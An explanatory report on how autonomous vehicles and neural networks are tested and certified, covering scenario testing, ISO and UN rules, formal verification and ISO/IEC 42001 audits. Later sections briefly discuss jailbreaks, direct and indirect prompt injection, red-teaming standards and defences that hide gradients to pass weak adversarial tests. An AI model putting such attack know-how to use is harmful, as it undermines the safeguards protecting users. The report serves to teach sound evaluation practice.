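Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the think tank RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let *R* be the probability that a car gets through one mile without a death, so that *R*ⁿ is the probability that it gets through *n* miles. A tester who wants 95% confidence has to keep driving until a car no safer than a human driver would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. For a confidence level *C*, that distance is

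*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. By the same method, one death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars, which had driven further than any others, had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles would be enough to draw some conclusions about the injury rate.

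The formula also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes during the test, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Strictly, the count restarts with every major software update and every new city. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), waiting for the result could also lead to more deaths, because cars that reach the road early may improve faster and save more lives overall, although a bad crash could turn the public against them.

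RAND's suggested alternatives, which GlobalSpec listed at the time, included simulators and scenario testing. Most miles are uneventful, and a scenario test skips them. Its logic is easiest to see if the crash rate is written as a sum over situations:

crashes per mile = Σ *f*ₛ × *p*ₛ

Here *f*ₛ is how often situation *s* comes up per mile, and *p*ₛ is the probability that the car crashes when it does. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles, a fleet has to drive 100 million miles to encounter a thousand, while a simulator can run a thousand in an afternoon. But the simulator only gives *p*ₛ. Somebody has to estimate *f*ₛ from recordings of real traffic, and the sum omits any situation that nobody has thought of, however dangerous.

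### Describing a scenario so that others can run it

To choose scenarios, testers first need to know the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive by itself. These include the types of road, the speeds, the weather, the time of day and often a particular area. A robotaxi firm might limit its cars to mapped streets in one city and keep them off the road in snow. A system for motorways needs tests in which other cars cut in at high speed, but none with trams. For safety, the car must also detect when it is about to leave its domain and then hand over to a driver or stop safely. ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives makers and regulators a common vocabulary for describing these domains.

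Scenarios were once hard to share because simulators used their own file formats. Two formats from ASAM, an industry association for vehicle-testing standards, now let firms share them, as ART's format does for attacks on image classifiers. An OpenDRIVE file describes the fixed road: the shape of each lane, slopes, junctions, markings and signs. An OpenSCENARIO file describes what happens on that road. It lists the vehicles and pedestrians, their starting positions and speeds, and a series of events, each with a trigger. For a cut-in, the file might make the car in front change lane over three seconds once the gap between the two cars has fallen to 20 metres. Another firm can load both files, put its own driving software in control of the car behind, and run the test.

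Engineers usually write a scenario at three levels of detail, a practice that spread from PEGASUS, a German research project that began in 2016. For the cut-in, they begin with a sentence such as "On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves into the test car's lane." They then replace it with parameters and ranges, such as a test-car speed of 60 to 130 km/h, a speed difference of up to 70 km/h and a gap of 5 to 100 metres. Finally, they pick one value from each range to produce a scenario that a simulator can run.

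The number of combinations grows quickly. Eight speeds, ten speed differences, twenty gaps and five durations for the lane change make 8,000 runs, and adding four kinds of weather and three light levels makes 96,000. Testers therefore take samples, or search for the combinations where the car begins to fail, much as PGD searches for a harmful change to a picture. Unlike PGD, this search must stay within realistic traffic behavior, because a developer would learn nothing useful from a crash with a car that moves sideways at 100 km/h.

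A run also needs a rule for pass or fail. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, has one for cut-ins. The system must avoid a crash with a slower car that cuts in if

TTC > *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35.

*TTC* is the time to collision in seconds if neither car changes speed, measured when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm over the lane marking, and *v* is the speed difference in metres per second. The formula assumes that the test car starts braking after 0.35 seconds and slows at 6 metres per second squared. At a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the test car closes 3.5 metres during the delay and another 8.3 while braking, so it needs a gap of 11.8 metres.

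| Gap | Speed difference | Time to collision | Threshold | If the car crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 s | 1.18 s | It fails |
| 12 m | 10 m/s | 1.2 s | 1.18 s | It fails |
| 8 m | 10 m/s | 0.8 s | 1.18 s | The rule excuses it |
| 20 m | 20 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.02 s | The rule excuses it |

The rule also excuses the car if the other car's sideways movement was visible for less than 0.72 seconds beforehand. Regulators chose all these numbers, and if they had assumed stronger braking, some of the excused crashes would count as failures.

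The ASAM formats do not specify how tyres grip a wet road or how spray affects a camera's image, so each simulator models these in its own way. The same scenario file for a cut-in can therefore produce a collision in one simulator and not in another, so a developer also has to compare its simulator with runs on a test track.

### Pooling scenarios, and what firms keep back

Safety Pool is a scenario database set up by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI. Its operators say it holds hundreds of thousands of scenarios, drawn from accident records, insurance claims, traffic recordings and engineers' analyses of how a system could fail. Each scenario is labelled by operational design domain, so a firm with a motorway system can search for vehicles cutting in during rain. The operators designed the database as an exchange, so that firms would contribute scenarios in order to use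 those of others.

One objection to public scenario libraries is that firms will contribute only the scenarios they don't mind rivals having. If a test car costs $2 a mile to run and a strange situation turns up once in five million miles, a firm spends $10 million to find it, and sharing it saves every rival that expense. The scenario may also reveal a weakness in the firm's own car, which a lawyer could use after a crash. The public library is therefore likely to contain mostly well-known situations and few that only a large fleet has met.

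An exchange helps only if it values a rare scenario above a common one, which is difficult before anyone else has seen the scenario. Firms can remove some sensitive detail by sharing an OpenSCENARIO file, which gives positions and speeds without the camera footage. But if the car failed because low sun hid a motorcycle, a file that gives only the motorcycle's position will not reproduce the failure in another firm's simulator. Shared scenarios therefore test a car's decisions better than its perception.

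A regulator can inspect firms' private scenarios without passing them on to rivals, which avoids the problem of pricing them. The regulator can then find situations that one firm has covered and another has overlooked, but not those that no firm has encountered.

### What each standard adds

The cut-in can go wrong for different reasons, and the industry has written its standards largely around those reasons.

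ISO 26262, published in 2011, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a radar losing power as another car changes lanes. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and whether a driver could still prevent the crash. Ratings run from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. Fewer hazards count as controllable when the car has no driver to step in.

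A car can also crash when every part is working as its engineers intended. In 2016 a Tesla with its driver-assistance system switched on drove under a lorry in Florida because neither the system nor the driver had picked out the white trailer against a bright sky. ISO 21448, a full standard since 2022, covers such hazards, which come from the limits of sensors and software or from foreseeable misuse. Developers following it must reduce the risk in known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither task has a natural end, so they have to argue that they have done enough.

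ISO 34502 (2022) explains how to build and use a set of scenarios for that purpose. It groups causes of danger by whether they affect the car's perception, the surrounding traffic or the car's own movement. In the cut-in, these could be glare, the other driver's manoeuvre and a slippery road. The car has to avoid crashes that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which is why the UN rule excuses a car that had no time to brake.

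These methods are hard to apply to neural networks, because engineers can't trace a safety requirement to particular lines of code. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the older standards to AI components. It also applies safety requirements to the training data. If the car must recognise motorcycles that cut in at night, for example, the developer has to show that the data contain enough examples of them. "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

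UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One claim in a safety case might be that the car handles cut-ins on motorways as well as a careful driver. The argument would be that the tests cover the cut-ins that happen in traffic and that the simulator is accurate, and the evidence would be traffic recordings, simulation results and track tests that match the simulations. Because the case links claims to evidence, a reader can see which claim fails if a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong. UL 4600 lists many subjects that the argument must address, but prescribes no test or passing score. A company writes the case for its own product and may stop looking for counter-evidence once the argument seems complete, so the standard calls for an independent assessor.

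### The UN rules of June 2026

Governments have now made the safety case part of international vehicle rules, which they negotiate in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body with members from several dozen countries (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

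The rules were issued as two texts because they fall under two treaties. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and a car approved in one can be sold in the others. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that the United States, China and Canada have joined, and each country decides whether to write the regulation into its own law. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favor, and 13 countries voted for the text under the 1998 agreement, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

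Both cover cars that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including those that can still ask a person to take over. The maker must show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". It must keep an audited safety management system and submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that regulators will audit the maker's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. After the sale, the car must record safety data, and the maker must report critical events promptly and performance figures every year. Mondaq also notes an assumption that the software will not learn while driving in a way that changes its behaviour, so the car on the road stays the same as the one the authority assessed.

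The co-chair of the drafting group said that the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They have no central formula like the one in Regulation 157. This leaves room for designs nobody has thought of yet, but it makes the result depend on how well each authority can question a company's argument. An approval from a lenient authority is also valid in stricter countries. The forum is preparing guidance so that authorities interpret the rules the same way, which Mondaq expected later in 2026.

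China has gone further towards fixed tests. Its mandatory national standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, also requires a safety case review and a human benchmark. It adds more detailed technical requirements and a unified set of test scenarios, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Fixed scenarios and a thorough review of the safety case have much the same strengths and weaknesses as AutoAttack and adaptive attacks, respectively. Combining them therefore seems sensible, as long as examiners do not treat good scores as a substitute for reading the safety case.

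The secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules told AFP he expected them to enter into force in January 2027, The Korea Herald reported. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) said they would do so about one month after adoption. According to Mondaq, the shorter period applies to the Global Technical Regulation, which has no force in a country until that country acts. The United States supported the text but had no federal safety rule for automated driving as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In the EU, the new regulation will become part of vehicle type approval, which is separate from the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires for other products.

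### Whether the tests predict safety on the road

There is now enough road data to say a good deal about one company, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It reports over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes in Waymo's table, which implies about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

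These are the company's own figures, but others have found large reductions too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. Police-reportable crashes were 68% less frequent for Waymo across three of the four markets, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), but in Austin, the fourth, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers.

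Insurance claims are another measure of safety, and they don't depend on the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference.

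Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but this doesn't settle how its death rate compares with the national rate. The calculation requires that no one die in those miles, and in January 2025 one person died when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. Waymo has also changed its software over those miles. Its taxis keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), while the national death rate includes every kind of road.

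*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared the types of crash that self-driving cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort US incident reports into the categories of a national sample of human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of self-driving crashes as of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the self-driving car ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into it, whereas for human drivers the two were equally common. The model's labels matched the reports' structured fields on crash type only 74% of the time, but the main results mostly held when Jang checked them against this error.

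The type of crash closest to a cut-in is a sideswipe between vehicles going the same way, and its share of serious crashes depends on which towed vehicles are counted. If a tow of either vehicle makes a crash serious, sideswipes make up 2.2 times as large a share of self-driving crashes as of human ones. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, their share is about a third as large as in human crashes. Fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even when it has little damage. Operators also fill in the same federal form differently, which makes their reports harder to compare. Waymo entered "None" as the driver of its driverless cars, while its former rival Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "None" in the years 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and one other.

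None of this work tests whether cars that do well in scenario tests have fewer crashes. Testing this would require scenario scores and road records for many different systems, and only a few operators publish their mileage. Scenario testing could explain Waymo's road record, but so could its costly sensors, detailed maps or years of supervised driving.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then misread the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safe after a crash, and a scenario library that tested only the first impact would have missed the dragging, which was the worst part of the incident.

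Some researchers want to replace fixed scenarios with simulated traffic in which dangerous situations arise without being scripted. *TeraSim* (2025) argues that simulators with predefined cases struggle to estimate real crash rates. In its simulator, Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, crashed once per 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The program received perfect information about its surroundings, so the test measured its decisions but not its perception. Checking the estimated crash rate would require data from the same program on real roads.

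### What does not carry over to general-purpose AI

A motorway system's operational design domain fits on a few pages, and a tester can reject any scenario outside it. People use the same language model for medical questions, contracts and computer code. Its developer can publish a list of intended uses but has no equivalent of making a car refuse to drive in snow. The cut-in has a handful of numerical parameters, and the laws of motion determine whether the car could have stopped, but no such formula determines whether an answer about a drug was careful enough.

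Other drivers are careless, but few are trying to make a self-driving car crash. Testers can therefore use traffic recordings to estimate how often another car cuts in dangerously, and a failure that occurs once in a billion miles may be acceptable. But an attacker who finds a chatbot jailbreak can repeat it at will and share it with others, so its past frequency and averages over typical conversations are poor guides to the future risk.

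Road safety also has a benchmark for human drivers, built from decades of police reports, insurance claims and mileage surveys. A crash leaves damage that somebody is likely to report, while the harm from a chatbot's bad advice may happen months later, where the developer cannot see it. The safety case is easier to transfer because its form does not depend on roads or miles, and some frontier developers have begun to write similar arguments for their models. These developers still need evidence to support their arguments, and they have no fleet record to check it against.

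## International standards for measuring neural network robustness, from 2017

Carmakers can follow ISO standards written for cars, but makers of other products that use neural networks needed methods that would work for any application. In 2017, ISO, which publishes international standards for most industries, and IEC, which publishes them for electrical technology, set up a joint committee on AI called SC 42. The committee has since produced common terms and methods for measuring robustness, but it has not set a minimum score for products.

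### How SC 42 makes a standard

Countries are the members of SC 42, each represented by its national standards body, which gathers comments from companies, researchers and officials at home. A standard begins as a proposal. If enough members vote for it and promise to provide experts, a working group writes drafts until the committee considers the text ready for a twelve-week vote by the national bodies. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating SC 42 members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The working group then deals with the comments, and a final draft may go through a shorter vote before publication.

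SC 42's first full standard on robustness was ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), part 2 of the 24029 series. The national vote on ISO/IEC's draft (2022) ran from 12 July to 4 October 2022. SC 42 registered ISO/IEC's final draft in January 2023, and the standard came out on 1 August.

ISO/IEC's part 1 (2021) is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The report describes three groups of methods for assessing robustness. Statistical methods measure performance on a sample of inputs, formal methods try to prove that a property holds for every input in a range, and empirical methods include field trials and benchmarks.

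Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. The text is dated 8 December 2025, and the national vote closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's listing of the ISO/IEC draft. If the remaining steps take as long as they did for Part 2, Part 3 will be published around February 2027.

### Four properties of a network

Part 2 defines four properties that a formal method can check. Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. A hospital might require that X-ray software give the same label when an image is up to 10% darker. Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change. It suits networks that estimate a quantity. If a network predicts how long an aircraft part will last, engineers might require that a 5% error in one sensor change the prediction by no more than 20 hours.

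Relevance is how the inputs rank in importance. In an example from ISO/IEC's part 2, a developer checks whether the pixels that matter most for recognising a vehicle lie on a particular part of it, such as the wheels. Experts may disagree about such results, because two networks can rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable. Part 2 therefore recommends deciding beforehand how to settle disagreements, for example by a vote.

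Reachability describes whether a system that acts repeatedly can ever enter a certain state. For a network that steers aircraft away from each other, that state is a collision. Checking reachability requires both the network and a model of how the aircraft moves after each command.

Each requirement applies to a domain, which is a set of possible inputs, not just a list of test images. The domain usually surrounds a single example, such as one photograph of a car rotated by up to 5 degrees either way. A proof then covers only that photograph. A global requirement covers all possible inputs, but is easier to write for inputs such as an aircraft's speed and distance than for pixels, which have no meaning individually.

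### A proof by intervals

Suppose a program gives each case a score based on two inputs and accepts the case if the score is above zero:

*s* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 0.5.

At (0.6, 0.4) the score is 1.5. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the first term can move the score by at most 0.3 and the second by at most 0.2. The score therefore stays between 1.0 and 2.0, which proves the decision is stable. Unlike a failed search with PGD, this proof rules out every attack within the limit.

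If each input may change by up to 0.4, the score can fall by 2.0, to −0.5. The score reaches −0.5 at (0.2, 0.8), so this point is a counterexample and the decision is not stable. A user can also ask for the largest stable range. Each unit of change can lower the score by 5, so the decision is stable for all changes smaller than 1.5 / 5 = 0.3.

Networks with hidden layers are harder, because their internal values depend on the same inputs. Take a network with two hidden values:

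*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
*s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.45.

With the input again at (0.6, 0.4) and changes of up to 0.1 allowed, *h*₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.4. Combining the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂ gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, so the method can't prove that the score stays positive.

But no input produces that score, because *h*₁ is 0.8 only when *x*₁ is 0.5, and *h*₂ is 0.4 only when *x*₁ is 0.7. In this range the score is 2*x*₂ − 0.45, which never falls below 0.15. The decision is stable, but the bounds are too loose to show it. Part 2 calls such a result inconclusive, the third possible outcome after a proof and a counterexample.

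One remedy is to split the range. If the verifier, the program that searches for a proof, treats *x*₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 separately from 0.6 to 0.7, the lower bound is 0.05 in both halves, which completes the proof. But in a large network, the bounds get looser with each layer, and each round of splitting can double the number of pieces. Thirty rounds could produce a billion pieces, so the verifier may run out of time.

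### Testing a sample instead

A statistical test can handle a network of any size because it only needs to run the network. In the first program above, if both inputs change at random by up to 0.4, the score turns negative about 3.3% of the time. A formal method reports that the decision is unstable, whereas a statistical test that allows 5% failures passes it. The statistical result is more useful to a buyer worried about noisy sensors, but an attacker would deliberately choose an input that makes the score negative, such as (0.2, 0.8).

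ISO/IEC's draft of part 3 (2025) describes several such tests. A tester can compare a system's performance under normal and unusual conditions and measure the drop. For a system built to recognise speech from Germany, the unusual conditions might include a poor microphone, which is within its domain, or Austrian German, which is outside it. A tester can also apply one change to many inputs, such as swapping neighbouring letters in a sentence, and count how often the output changes when it shouldn't. Another method estimates the probability of a rare failure by sampling more heavily from inputs where failures are likely.

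The draft's advice on attackers is much less detailed. Its two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness recommends counting errors under a fixed maximum change, and the methods it names include PGD and the fast method that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. The clause doesn't require an adaptive attack, so a defence that merely hides its gradient, like most of those that Athalye and colleagues re-tested in 2018, could do well in a test that follows it.

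### No pass mark

Neither part 2 nor the draft of part 3 sets a general pass mark. Part 3 requires the organisation to choose a threshold before the assessment, based on the task and good practice, and to justify it in writing. For example, X-ray software might be 94% accurate on images from a fixed machine and 88% accurate on images from a portable one. This six-point drop would pass if the maker had chosen a maximum drop of eight points, but fail if it had chosen five.

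Choosing a threshold beforehand prevents a maker from adjusting it to fit the final result. But a maker that sets no threshold at the start may set one during development, after measuring the system's baseline performance.

The user also chooses the domain, and this choice may matter more than the threshold. If a maker leaves portable machines out of the domain, tests of that domain don't have to cover them. The draft requires documentation of the intended domain, so a hospital can see the omission if it asks for the document, but not if it is only told that the maker followed ISO/IEC 24029. The hospital also can't treat that statement as a certificate, because these documents describe measurements. Companies can obtain certification on ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI.

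### How large a network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers that began in 2020, is the best place to see what formal methods can do. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The 2026 competition had 3,618 questions about 553 networks, and the organisers ran every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an inconclusive result, and they lost 150 for a wrong answer.

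The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Some of the 18 questions about it allow a change to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 numbers in the picture. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Another network in the competition had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, which gives a verifier far fewer directions to search. The organisers can include a question even if no one can answer it.

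The developer of one set of classifiers in the 2026 competition ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that won that year, on 10,000 pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The table below shows how often the tool reached each of the three outcomes on CIFAR-10. The last column follows by subtraction.

| Network and limit on changes | Correct on unaltered pictures | Proved stable | Out of time | Counterexample |
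|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |

At 2/255 the standard network has the higher proved figure. But if all the unfinished cases turned out to be stable, the wide network would lead with 74.61% to the standard network's 72.62%. A buyer who compares only the proved figures might therefore choose the less robust network.

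Requiring a proof also means accepting lower accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 score on the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255 is 75.28%, while the best proved figure in the table at that limit is 35.49%. The gap shows how much measured performance a buyer might give up to have a proof. It doesn't measure how much the leaderboard overstates robustness, because the two figures come from different networks with different training.

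Verifiers can have bugs too, so the competition includes questions with known answers. In one set, the designers hid counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, to catch tools that claim a proof where none exists. Disputes can also arise because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Under the earlier rules, the judges could in principle have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for the same question. In 2026 they stopped counting a counterexample as refuting another tool's proof if it worked only within a small tolerance.

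The competition is not a fully neutral test, because contestants propose many of its benchmarks. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed at least seven of the 24 in the main track, and some of those excluded cases that a basic version of the team's method could prove. All participants vote on which benchmarks belong in that track, which limits any one team's influence.

### What this means for language models

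Language models are transformers, networks that weigh each part of the input against all the others. ISO/IEC's part 2 identifies this step as the hardest part of a transformer to verify. The competition's benchmark for image transformers has two networks, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, which their designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 90,000 times the size of the larger one.

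The competition includes a text benchmark, with tasks such as detecting whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers shortened to 30 entries, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the list into one of two classes. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. A verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model, and a wording the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box.

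Faster computers would not remove this difficulty. A verifier can check a huge number of images at once because their pixel values fill a continuous range, but prompts have no comparable range. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a jailbreak may have the same aim as the original request but completely different wording. Formal proofs are therefore realistic for a small network that controls a machine or screens messages, but not for showing that a general-purpose chatbot will refuse every harmful request.

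### Testing, red teaming and names for attacks

SC 42's newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers AI testing more broadly. Part 3 combines formal methods with simulation and evaluation, and applies to whole systems, including their non-AI parts. The first vote on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) opened on 18 July 2025. SC 42 registered a second ISO/IEC draft for approval in February 2026.

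The committee has also planned a part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find failures that a fixed test would miss. Such a standard can't list the successful attacks in advance, but it could require testers to record how long they worked and what access they had. A buyer could then tell whether testers spent an afternoon typing prompts or three months with access to the model's internals.

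Testers also need shared definitions. A vendor that claims its chatbot resists prompt injection may have tested hostile messages from users, hostile text in web pages, or both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a shared vocabulary for attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) and revised it in March 2025. The report classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

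For systems that classify or predict, NIST distinguishes attacks on the input, tampering with training data or the model, and attempts to extract private information. For generative models, it separates direct prompting by a user, which includes jailbreaks, from indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are in content the model reads. It also treats misuse as a separate attacker goal. An attacker who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon hasn't damaged the model or stolen its data, so the older categories of computer security fit poorly.

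### Whether the standards came too early

SC 42 arguably should have waited. Part 2 describes formal methods for neural networks as fairly recent and still under investigation. It also claims that they apply to all types of neural network, which seems too broad given how small the transformers in the competition are. The tools also change quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier that came second in 2026 took its two developers two months to build, mostly by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. A national vote, which is only one stage of approving a standard, takes three months.

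The usual reply is that common definitions must come before thresholds. The UN rule for cut-ins on motorways, for example, sets a minimum time to collision, which would be useless if regulators hadn't also specified when to start measuring. Similarly, a regulator can't sensibly require 90% stability for X-ray software until everyone agrees on what counts as a change in the image and whether the figure comes from a proof or a sample.

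This is a good defence of the four properties, since their definitions don't depend on any particular tool, but a weaker one of part 3's short list of attacks, which researchers had overtaken years before the committee drafted it. VNN-COMP handles changing details more practically. Its shared format for writing verification questions, VNN-LIB, long lacked a precise grammar, so tools interpreted the same file in slightly different ways. In 2026, researchers released a stricter version with ready-made software for reading it, and every benchmark in that year's main track was available in the new version. SC 42 could likewise keep its definitions in the standard and refer testers to a list of attacks that specialists update every year.

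## Certificates for AI organisations and products, from 2023

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI standard against which companies can be certified. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Certification bodies and start-ups have since added schemes for individual products and for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to work towards a goal over several steps.

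Certificates cover different things depending on the scheme. For the maker of the X-ray software, one could mean that the company manages AI in an orderly way, that its tumour detector did well in independent tests, or that its agent for booking follow-up scans withstood repeated attacks. None of these guarantees the others. A company may manage AI well and still sell a mediocre detector, or sell a good one without being able to say which data it was trained on.

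### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The X-ray company would first choose the scope of its management system, meaning the products, sites and activities the system covers. It could include the tumour detector and leave out a chatbot it also sells. A hospital that buys the chatbot would learn nothing about it from the certificate.

Next, the company decides which risks it is willing to accept and identifies the risks its products carry. Elevate Consult, which prepares firms for certification, says they must assess the risks, assess the AI system's effects, and decide how to treat each risk. Suppose the company finds that its detector is less accurate on images from portable machines, so it will miss some patients' tumours. The company can accept the risk, avoid it by telling hospitals not to use such images, transfer some of the cost to an insurer, or reduce the risk by training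 the detector on more portable images.

The company then writes a statement of applicability, which records whether it has implemented each control in an annex to the standard. The annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Certification Review*. Control A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation, and a separate group of controls covers the origin and quality of data, according to a webinar by the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026). For the X-ray company, A.6.2.4 might mean testing every new version on 500 portable images before release.

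An outside certification body then audits the company in two stages. Stage 1 is a document review and planning visit, as LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* explains. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the system works in practice, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. This stage usually takes one to three weeks. The auditors might ask for the test records of the last three versions and find that the company released one version without the portable-image test. The company would have to correct this before getting its certificate.

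The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditors return for shorter surveillance visits. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, these visits check how the system is operating and review a sample of the controls. Renewing the certificate requires another full audit.

Auditors look for evidence that the company tested the detector and acted on the results, but they don't run the test themselves. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, as with the thresholds in ISO/IEC 24029. A company that tolerates a large drop in accuracy on portable images can therefore pass the same audit as a competitor that tolerates only a small one. Their certificates would look the same, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains no robustness score.

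Several well-known AI developers hold such certificates. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, covering services including Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several companies. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. BSI certified Darktrace, which makes AI software for detecting cyber attacks. A buyer can infer from the certificates that these companies have procedures for managing AI risk, but not how often a jailbreak works against Anthropic's models or how many attacks Darktrace's software misses.

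### Requirements for the auditors

A certification body experienced in auditing factories may have nobody who understands how neural networks fail. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, adding to ISO/IEC 17021-1, their general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the new standard sets competence criteria for auditors because this certification market is new. The standard covers matters specific to AI, such as ethics, data quality and transparency, according to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic received their certificates before these requirements were published.

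BSI is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the British, Dutch and American accreditation bodies. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* reported that BSI thought the market for AI certification was becoming "crowded" when it announced the British and Dutch accreditations. BSI says it won't provide both consultancy and certification to the same client where this may create a conflict of interest. Such a rule stops auditors from assessing their own work, but the client still chooses and pays the certification body, and can go to another one next time.

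### Schemes for single products

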